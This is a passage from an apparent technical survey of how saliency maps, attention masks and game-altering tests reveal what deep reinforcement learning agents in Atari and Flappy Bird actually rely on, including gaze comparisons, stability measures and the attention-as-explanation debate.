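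In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how the match between an agent's saliency maps and human gaze changes as the agent learns. They trained PPO agents on six games and made the maps with the blur method. These agents reach positions that good human players avoid, so the researchers could not always use real eye movements. Instead, they trained a network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look, and compared its predictions with the agents' maps on 100 frames per game.

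The agents' maps had an average correlation of 0.170 with the predicted gaze before training and 0.320 after. More than half of the final correlation was therefore present before training, since even an untrained network responds to bright, distinct objects, which also attract people's eyes. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.562 with real gaze, so errors in the predictions may account for part of the remaining difference.

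The match with gaze correlated with the agents' scores during training, at 0.813 on average. Guo and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention reliably predicts changes in performance. That is too strong, because each game had only ten checkpoints and both quantities tended to rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Their comparison across different learning algorithms, where the average correlation was 0.631, is better evidence.

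Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to sort the agents' mistakes. Just before an agent lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge, its map matched human gaze less than usual, which suggests that the agent had missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, the match before a lost life was closer than usual. In one frame, the agent's map highlighted both Pac-Man and a ghost, as a person's gaze would, but the agent still ran into the ghost. They interpret this to mean that the agent perceived the scene well but made a bad decision.

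The randomisation test is a reason to be cautious about that interpretation. These maps use the blur method's original score, which Huber and colleagues found depends little on the output layer. The ghost might be bright because it strongly affects the hidden layers, even if the output layer makes little use of it to choose a direction.

Researchers still use human gaze as a benchmark. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a comparison of agent and human attention using Atari-HEAD. *CR-Eyes* (2026) models how people sample the screen while playing and compares its agent's gaze with the same recordings. That agent could identify the player's character as important and still fail to play effectively.

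### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it fits what a person would expect. Human gaze can measure plausibility but not fidelity, which depends on what the network computes. For example, if someone used the gaze predictor's output as the saliency map for every Atari agent, the map would match predicted human gaze perfectly. But it would fail the randomisation test completely, because scrambling the agent's weights would not change it.

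A faithful map can also look wrong. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors and found that the maps were most like human gaze at 0.9. At 0.9999, the Breakout map highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. This makes sense for an agent that gives distant rewards almost full weight, since the number of lives affects how long the game will last. If the agent uses that number, a map that left it out would be a worse explanation of the agent, even though it would match human gaze better.

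Gaze records only part of what people use, because a player can remember where an object is or track it without looking straight at it. Guo and colleagues therefore added a measure that penalises an agent's map mainly for missing places where people look, rather than for marking extra ones. They recommend using mismatches with gaze to find frames worth investigating, then changing the game to test what the agent responds to.

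A direct test of fidelity would need an agent whose workings are already known. The hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues came close, because the researchers had planted the cue themselves. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) calls human gaze a "behavioural surrogate" and proposes testing explanation methods on the Atari console itself. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console in software so that gradients can pass through it, and their versions reproduce the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly in all 64 supported games. Researchers could check, for example, whether a gradient map correctly traces an object on the screen back to the joystick. So far Maier and colleagues have shown only that such tests are feasible and have not ranked any methods. A method that succeeds on the console could still fail on an agent, because a program that draws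 a game works very differently from a network that has learned to play it.

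## Changing the game to test what a map suggests

Insertion tests and gaze data evaluate the map itself, but people usually use a map to support a claim about how the agent plays, such as that it aims at tunnels. Such a claim can be wrong even if every marked pixel affects the network. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey and colleagues tested several claims by changing the game and checking whether the saliency changed as expected if the claim were true.

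### From marked pixels to a claim

A game keeps an internal state, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and draws each frame from it. Most saliency methods alter the finished frame rather than the state, often producing an image that the game could never draw. The map shows how the network responds to those altered pixels. Viewers use the map and the agent's play to infer how the agent treats objects and what strategy it follows, but several explanations can fit the same map. If the map highlights a gap in the Breakout wall, the agent might be aiming at gaps, or it might only be responding strongly to that part of the screen.

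Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to an image, which Flappy Bird can illustrate:

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring the end of a pipe |
| Semantics-preserving | The game state, but not the concept in the claim | Moving the bird and the pipes down ten rows, which keeps the distance between them |
| Fat-hand | The game state and, by accident, another relevant concept | Moving only the bird to test its height, which also changes its distance from the pipe |

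Saliency maps are mostly made by distorting the game image. Distortions produced identical maps for the imaginary Flappy Bird agents A and B, but moving the bird and the pipe together revealed the difference between the agents.

### How often researchers tested their claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment:

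| Type of map | Claims | With an explanation | With an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur and similar | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Seventeen of the claims come from a single paper, so the much-cited figure of 7% depends heavily on one group's practices. Two of the 11 papers tested a claim.

In one of those two papers, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. When they put an extra pellet beside a path the agent had taken in training, it ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. When they turned the aliens' triangular formation around in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the other paper, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They ran several games, and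 the agent mostly died of suffocation.

Some claims were too vague to test. One was that a diver in Seaquest is "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at", and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood the diver. A testable version would be that the agent fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same place.

Four of the claims concern the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues, which they said "attends to very little besides its own paddle: not even the ball". None of the four was tested experimentally. Tests on the hint-pixel agents had shown that the blur method can find a planted cue, but not that this Pong agent had memorised its moves.

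### Turning a claim into an experiment

Atrey and colleagues put each claim in a standard form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a change to the game that moves or alters the objects but leaves the concept in the claim intact.
2. Make the change in Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which researchers can set every part of the game state. Toybox then draws the frame in the normal way.
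3. Make a saliency map of the new frame and average the saliency in a box around each object.
4. Compare this with the original map. If the agent has learned what the claim says, the pattern of saliency should still fit the claim.

The study trained one A2C agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object maps for each. Neither agent had a memory like the LSTM in the 2018 Pong agent. Changing the game repeatedly would work less well on an agent with memory, because its memory could still hold the game as it was before each change.

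The last step assumes that a network that recognises an object will respond to it similarly anywhere on the screen. Convolutional filters work the same way everywhere, but the fully connected layers after them have separate weights for each location. An agent could therefore recognise a tunnel on either side of the wall and still produce a brighter map on one side, so a failed test weakens a claim but doesn't rule it out.

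### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The Breakout map was bright around a tunnel in the bricks. The hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify partly finished tunnels and moved its paddle to hit the ball towards them.

Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern and also shifted it sideways by different amounts. The saliency should have moved with the tunnel, but it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still did not match the original pattern. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

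The paper presents this result as a series of maps, so readers have to judge the size of the change by eye. The experiment also measured only saliency, although the hypothesis was about where the agent hits the ball. A more direct test would let the agent keep playing with the shifted wall and count how often the ball reaches the tunnel. The result is evidence against the agent having a general skill of aiming at any tunnel, but it may still have learned to use a tunnel in one place.

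### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must travel every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the same score tends to come up at the same point in a game that always runs the same way.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the agent's reward and the saliency of the display over 1,000 time steps, with 50 samples. Play got worse by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the display, however, stayed close to its original pattern. They then measured how far the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency:

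| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Same number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

Even the strongest correlation, 0.274, means saliency accounts for less than 8% of the variation in reward. The paper says only one of the correlations for object maps is statistically significant, but its table shows three. Part of the correlation may come from the scoring. When an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero for the rest of the 1,000 steps and froze its reward, so both would differ from the original game at the same time.

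Changing the score display hurt the agent's play, which confirmed that the display affects the agent, as the map suggested. But the map could not show how it does so. The wrong score would make the agent play worse whether it uses the score to find its way or simply reacts badly to unusual digits. The map also looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so it was a poor guide to behaviour.

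### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies seemed to become more salient as they got closer to the player. The hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured again. A negative correlation in this table means that closer enemies were more salient:

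| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemies moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemies moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The paper gives −0.298 for enemy 2 in the first column, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits −0.030.)

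The hypothesis clearly failed with object maps. Only enemy 4 was noticeably more salient when close, and even that effect almost disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

The paper reports no correlation between distance and salience for the blur maps, but the results are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when closer, and none of these results is likely to be due to chance. The visual impression therefore had some basis, although distance accounted for only 4% to 10% of the variation in salience. When the researchers moved the enemies, only enemy 1, which also had the most data, still showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

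As in Breakout, the test did not measure the hypothesised behaviour, which was avoiding enemies. Distance may also be the wrong property to test, because a distant enemy approaching the player can be more dangerous than a close one moving away.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Greydanus and colleagues concluded from their map that the Pong agent had memorised moves that beat one particular opponent. Later experiments confirmed that Pong agents can depend on their opponent, but for a different reason.

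The computer opponent in Atari Pong follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents use this clue. In its custom version of Pong, agents did much better against an opponent that always followed the ball than against one that followed it only when the ball was approaching. But the opponent that always followed the ball may simply have been easier to beat.

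In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence while inspecting an agent they had designed, called a SCoBot. It receives a list of objects, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and chooses actions with a decision tree. In one Pong position, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The researchers then recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable clue.

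To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep agents trained on normal Pong both dropped to about the level of random play. New SCoBots trained without any information about the opponent played normal Pong about as well as the originals, averaging 17.5 points compared with 17.2, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

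An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could hurt an agent's play for other reasons. A "lazy" opponent avoids this problem because its paddle stays on the screen. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, created one by editing the game's memory. When the ball is moving towards the agent, their program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The game should be no harder, but most agents went from winning to losing badly:

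| Agent | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, while IMPALA is an actor-critic method that learns from many copies of the game at once. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error, so agents commonly, but not inevitably, depend on the opponent.

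Varying the opponent's behaviour during training may also help. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that this made a DQN agent more robust.

Saliency maps had not revealed the dependence. In the work of Delfosse and colleagues, maps for the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. The opponent's paddle did affect the agents, so highlighting it was accurate. But a good human player would watch the same three objects, so nothing looked wrong. The maps could not show that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

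The 2018 map, by contrast, showed little besides the agent's own paddle. That agent had a memory and used a different learning algorithm, so the later tests don't settle whether it had memorised its moves. They also don't prove that the deep agents ignored the ball. Hiding the ball but leaving the opponent visible would help show how much each one matters.

### Other altered Atari games

The lazy opponent is part of HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The first version, in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 on over 33 games. They include Breakout and Amidar, which allows a rough comparison with the earlier case studies:

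| Game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, original | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| All bricks red | 144 | 413 | 247 |
| Paddle and ball red | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Amidar, original | 867 | 1,052 | 1,215 |
| Enemies look like pigs | 480 | 1,313 | 1,122 |
| Player looks like a paint roller | 71 | 271 | 205 |

A map that highlights the ball and paddle in Breakout would correctly show which objects matter, but not that the agent fails when their colour changes.

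Recolouring the bricks red hardly affected the DQN agent in these tests, whereas recolouring them had badly hurt the performance of Beylier and colleagues' agents. The agents differed, and the new colours may have too, so one recolouring test cannot show whether DQN agents in general depend on the bricks.

Blüml and colleagues also tested more than 120 people on 15 games, with one altered version of each. Each person practised one original game, played it again for 15 minutes, and then played the altered version. People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong, and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Most of the agents' scores fell sharply. People always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement could come from practice, but the lazy opponent probably didn't make Pong harder.

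An agent's score can fall after a change to the game even if the agent did not rely on a misleading clue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but can also score points by punching monkeys. Agents often learn to stay at the bottom and punch. When the researchers removed the monkeys, the DQN agent's score fell from 9,669 to 19, partly because it had lost its main source of points. The drop shows that the agent had learned a different goal from the intended one, but gives little evidence of which pixels it used.

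Such tests are becoming easier to run. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, with code that researchers can change directly. A PPO agent can train on 100 million steps of play in under an hour. They trained agents on 15 normal games and tested them on altered versions without further training, and performance usually dropped. Agents trained on the original Atari games generally don't transfer to the rewritten ones, so researchers still need tools such as HackAtari to examine existing agents.

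### What maps are still good for

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that a map is an easy way to get ideas, since making one requires only the agent and a frame, while changing a game requires access to its memory or a rewritten version. Atrey and colleagues accept this use, and their own procedure starts from a map. In Pong, the opponent's paddle was bright on the map, which could have prompted someone to hide it and see what happened, although the clue actually came from the decision tree.

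Beylier and colleagues test the agents' behaviour as well as measuring saliency, because they accept that saliency alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature. In Breakout, their maps suggested that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied on the bricks, and the recolouring test confirmed it.

Defenders can also object that altered games test agents in situations they may never face. In normal Pong, the opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can win by watching the opponent's paddle. The agent's 19 points are real, and its weakness matters only if the opponent changes, for example if a person takes over. An agent may also behave strangely in an altered game because everything after the change is unfamiliar, which makes it harder to tell what the agent was using before the change.

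Smaller changes can reduce this problem. In Pong, a researcher could move the opponent's paddle by a few pixels in an otherwise normal frame stack and see whether the agent's choice changes. The opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so their heights often differ slightly in normal play. If the agent moved up or down with the opponent's paddle while the ball stayed still, this would be good evidence that it uses that paddle in normal play too.

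## Why explanations differ between similar frames

In their 2021 Flappy Bird paper, Liu and colleagues say that attention masks are "inconsistent for local samples", because very different masks can lead to the same prediction. They also give inconsistency as one reason some survey participants struggled with the saliency maps. They do not report measuring this inconsistency on their own agents, and instead cite three other papers, two on text and one on data tables, handwritten digits and photographs.

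The complaint combines instability, where nearly identical frames get very different explanations, with non-uniqueness, where several different masks for the same frame all preserve the agent's action. Either problem can occur alone. A gradient map is unique because each frame has only one gradient, but it can change sharply from one frame to the next. A method that always marks the upper pipe is stable, but its explanation is not unique if marking the lower pipe would preserve the action equally well.

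### Measuring instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in an explanation by the change in the input. For each input $x_i$, they search for the nearby input $x_j$ that makes this ratio largest:

$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the explanation, as a list of scores, and $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains the inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. The result estimates a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change near one point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and allowed 200 tries per search, or 40 for the slower methods, LIME and SHAP (SHAP divides a prediction among the input features). Such a short search can miss the worst case, so the true constant may be higher.

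One study tested seven explanation methods, including gradient maps, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Adding random noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the network's confidence but changed the explanations considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion. The study also searched for the input changes that altered the explanations most, and these affected all seven methods. LIME was especially sensitive, which the study attributes to its use of image regions. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, a change that people could hardly see moved the network's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map looked completely different. Methods that perturb the input were less stable than those based on gradients.

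These results show that large changes can happen, but not how often they happen in normal use, because they come from a search for the worst case. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles $\hat{L}$, although the picture looks the same, so methods can be compared fairly only if their maps use a common scale.

A low $\hat{L}$ does not make an explanation accurate either. A map that always marks the centre of the screen has an $\hat{L}$ of zero, and would fail the parameter randomisation test. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanations with the known workings of simple models. LIME was the least stable method, but also the most accurate by two measures of similarity.

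### Two nearly equal frames

Black-and-white Flappy Bird frames need a larger $\epsilon$ because every pixel is 0 or 1, so two different frames are always at least 1 apart. For cases like this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a second version of the measure that compares only inputs from a sample, such as frames recorded during play.

Suppose the bird's silhouette is nine pixels wide and moves down one row. Nine pixels turn black and nine turn white, so the distance between the two frames is √18, or 4.24. If the saliency scores of the bird, the upper pipe edge and the lower pipe edge change from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the distance between the saliency maps is √0.18, or 0.424. The ratio of the map distance to the frame distance is therefore 0.1.

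Now take an agent that sees shades of grey, as Chen's did, and change the brightness of 100 pixels by 0.01. The images are only 0.1 apart. If the map changes by the same amount as before, the ratio is 4.24, about 42 times higher. To a viewer, the two changes in the map look equally drastic. But in the grey frames nothing in the game has changed, whereas in the silhouettes the bird has moved, so the agent may have good reason to respond differently. (The processing that produces the silhouettes would also remove most faint changes in brightness before they reached the network.)

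### When the agent's decision changes

Let $D$ be the Q-value of flapping minus the Q-value of waiting. Suppose $D$ is −0.02 in one frame, so the agent waits. The bird then drops one row, $D$ becomes +0.02, and the agent flaps. In both frames, hiding the upper pipe edge raises $D$ by 0.3 and hiding the lower edge reduces it by 0.3.

SARFA explains only the chosen action. In the first frame, hiding the upper edge reduces the share for waiting from 0.505 to 0.430, so the map marks the upper edge. In the second frame, hiding the lower edge reduces the share for flapping by the same amount, so the map marks the lower edge. The map changes because it explains a different action. The network's response to losing each edge is the same in both frames, so a map of $D$ would not change.

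Huber and colleagues warn that a map of a single Q-value can also change with the value of the state. When the bird clears a pipe and collects its reward, that value may change a lot while the agent's preference between flapping and waiting stays the same.

Agents with memory can also respond differently to identical frames. In Mott and colleagues' agent, the attention query depends on what happened earlier in the game, so the same frame can get two different masks, and both can be accurate.

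A few checks help show why a map changed. Running the method twice on the same frame shows how much of the change is random, which matters for LIME. Explaining the same action in both frames removes the effect of a switch in the agent's choice. If a blur or occlusion map still changes after that, the network's response to the altered images must have changed, because these maps measure that response. The network may still be reacting to how strange the altered images are, in which case the map says little about normal play.

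Whether an explanation should include such reactions depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a network may want to see everything that influences it, including unstable influences. Someone trying to understand both the network and the task needs to know which features the network uses consistently, so they may need an explanation that is more stable than the network itself. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that a model whose output changes smoothly near an input tends to have more stable explanations there.

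### Different attention, same prediction

The evidence that explanations are not unique comes from networks that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks in which a bidirectional LSTM processes the text and an attention layer then weights the words. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

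They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left a word out. This table gives the average agreement between the rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Texts | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leaving words out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
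| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Acute anaemia records | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple network processes each word separately. In the LSTM, each word's features can also contain information about the surrounding words, and Jain and Wallace think this is why its attention weights are misleading.

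They then changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. In one negative film review, the original attention was mainly on the word "waste". Shuffling the attention weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Weights that put the attention on "was" instead of "waste" produced the same output as the original.

For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 when no word gets weight in both sets. For many texts, they found weights close to this maximum. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them provide most of the evidence. They accept that the alternative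 weights could be equally valid explanations if attention only has to mark enough evidence, not all of it.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's comparison of rankings convincing but objected to their search for alternative weights. The network computes its weights with parameters learned with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights from outside, separately for every text. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first false.

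"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention, by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two sets of news texts, these versions had F1 scores of 0.960 and 0.934, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 with learned attention. The paper argued that attention can't explain a network's output if the network doesn't need it, and left both sets out of its later tests.

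Next, they trained complete networks to match the original's outputs while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. This is harder than changing the attention weights for one text at a time, because the same parameters have to work for every text. They still found networks with about the same F1 scores whose attention diverged from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51. When they trained copies only to match the outputs, the attention diverged by 0.04 to 0.10.

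Finally, they used the weights from both kinds of network to guide a simpler network that processed each word on its own. If the alternative attention were just as meaningful, it should be just as useful here:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
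| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

These are F1 scores. The original attention was clearly more useful on three of the four sets, so it had captured something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be an explanation, but that researchers should not treat it as the only faithful one. Liu and colleagues cite this paper in support of their complaint. Its results confirm that very different attention can produce equivalent predictions, but Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute that this makes attention useless as an explanation.

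*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate over using attention as an explanation relied mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) claim that later formal arguments against attention are incorrect, though they too studied text.

### What applies to games

Many alternative masks are also possible for game-playing agents, because each attention head in Mott and colleagues' agent spreads its weight over 540 locations and a Flappy Bird agent has only two actions. But a tolerance of 0.01 can do more harm in a game than in a film review, because a small error can reverse a close decision, as with the mimic trees. A fair test would let the agent keep playing with the alternative masks and compare its scores.

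Jain and Wallace's explanation for the weak agreement probably applies here too, because features in a convolutional network mix information from overlapping patches, much as the LSTM's features mix information from different words. Pham and Cangelosi's IFE uses separate squares, which makes it closer to the simple network, so its attention might agree better with gradients.

Comparing scores with and without attention is an easy way to check whether a game-playing network needs it. In Breakout, Nikulin and colleagues' Sparse FLS agent scored about the same as the standard network without attention. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, Breakout is therefore a poor game for judging whether that agent's attention explains its play.

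The defence of attention as an explanation applies only when the attention is part of the agent. SSINet's masks are not part of the agent, so if two masks have the same loss, there is no basis in the agent's own computation for preferring one over the other.

### Two pipe edges, one piece of information

In the Flappy Bird code described earlier, the gap between the pipes always has the same height, about 16 rows of the network's input, so the row of one pipe edge determines the row of the other. If the upper edge is at row 40, the lower one is at about row 56.

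Suppose an agent prefers flapping by 0.4 in this frame, and its preference falls to zero if it can find neither edge. The effect of blurring an edge depends on how its network uses the two edges:

| How the network locates the gap | Change from blurring the upper edge | Change from blurring the lower edge | Change from blurring both | Smallest mask that preserves the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
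| Upper edge only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Bird and upper edge |
| Half from each edge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Bird and either edge |
| Either edge, with the other as a backup | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Bird and either edge |

In the last two rows, two masks with no pipe pixels in common both preserve the action. SSINet's penalty on mask size favors masks that keep just one edge. Which edge is kept may depend on which covers fewer pixels or on how SSINet's training started. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the other edge.

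The blur method has the opposite problem with the backup network. When the method blurs one edge, the network uses the other, so neither edge appears on the map even though the agent needs at least one of them. Blurring pairs of locations would reveal this, but a grid of 256 points has 32,640 pairs. Working with objects takes much less computation, since the bird and the two pipe edges have only seven possible combinations. VisionMask also helps here, as it does with the two edges of a road, because it requires the agent to lose its preference once the marked pixels disappear.

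The first row shows why a duplicate clue in the game does not guarantee that more than one mask will work. If the network learned to use only the upper edge of the gap, a mask that keeps only the lower edge will fail. To help find out whether the network also uses the lower edge, a researcher could move that edge down a few rows, keep the upper edge in place, and see whether the agent's preference changes.

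Beylier and colleagues studied a similar overlap in a simulated arm that has to press the button matching the colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, so the agents could find them either by sight or from the position of their joints, and they relied mainly on their joints. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres gave significantly more saliency to the buttons, which suggests that the overlap had let the first agents ignore the buttons. The second task was also much harder, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups of agents differed in skill as well as in the clues they had.

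### How the three methods behave from frame to frame

Explanations can differ between similar frames when each frame has more than one valid explanation. If either pipe edge is enough to explain the agent's action, a method may highlight the upper edge in one frame and the lower edge in the next. The explanation then flickers, even if the agent responds to both frames in the same way. How likely this is depends on the method.

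A mimic tree uses the same splits for every frame. Two frames that match at every pixel tested along their path get the same super-pixels, even if they differ elsewhere. But if the bird's movement changes a pixel tested near the root, the frames take different branches and may have few super-pixels in common. The DQN may also respond differently to two frames that reach the same leaf, and the super-pixels would not show this difference.

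Saliency methods compute a separate map for each frame, so the maps of neighbouring frames may not agree. LIME may also divide two similar frames into different regions and draw different random samples. The blur method has no random step, but its scores depend slightly on where an object lies relative to the grid. If a ball moves from a grid point to a spot two pixels away both horizontally and vertically, the mask's weight on it falls to about 85% of its earlier value. If the network's output changes in proportion to the blur, the score, which squares that change, falls to about 73%, although the ball matters as much as before.

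A mask network such as SSINet applies the same learned weights to every frame, so when several masks are equally good, it will often produce the same one. This probably makes its masks smoother over time, but it doesn't guarantee smoothness, because a tiny change in a network's input can change its output a lot. Smoother masks could also miss a sudden change in what the agent uses.

The stability of built-in attention depends on the agent. Pham and Cangelosi call IFE's mask consistent, but they judged this only by eye.

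### Differences between training runs

Even if an explanation is stable for one agent, another agent trained the same way may use different features. *Let's Play Again* (2019) notes that randomness in training strongly affects how well an agent learns, and examines how much the scores of individual trained Atari agents vary. Two agents with similar scores could also have very different maps.

Beylier and colleagues found that Atari agents trained with the same algorithm tended to divide their saliency among the objects on the screen more similarly than agents trained with different algorithms. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms in each of four games, and ranked all 780 pairs of agents in each game by how different their divisions were. They compared the ranks using ANOSIM's R, which is 1 if every pair trained with the same algorithm is more alike than any pair trained with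 different algorithms, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. R ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with the 99 random rearrangements they used.

Agents from separate runs of the same algorithm generally had more similar averages than agents from different algorithms. But R depends only on the ranking, not on how large the differences were. Agents with the same averages could also have quite different maps for a particular frame.

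Changing the training conditions can have a larger effect. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared agents that controlled two simulated robot arms. Some saw randomly varied scenes in training, and some also received the positions of their joints. For one arm, the saliency maps differed between all the agents, while for the other they were more alike. The maps also did not reliably predict behaviour. When the researchers added an object of a different shape to the scene, it was bright on one agent's map and barely visible on another's, but both agents' performance fell by more than 70%.

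Mimic trees vary between runs too. In a given row, many of the bird's pixels turn white at the same time, so a tree can get almost the same result by splitting on any of them. A slightly different sample of frames could move the super-pixels without changing the tree's predictions much.

Liu and colleagues measured how consistent their object variables were between pairs of separately trained networks. They matched each variable in one network with its closest counterpart in the other and averaged the correlations. Their design produced more consistent variables than a standard design in all three games. This shows that separate training runs produced similar variables, but not whether the resulting explanations are more stable between frames than saliency maps or masks.

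### Ways to make explanations more consistent

One remedy is to average several maps of the same frame. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradient maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the averaged map can change:

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

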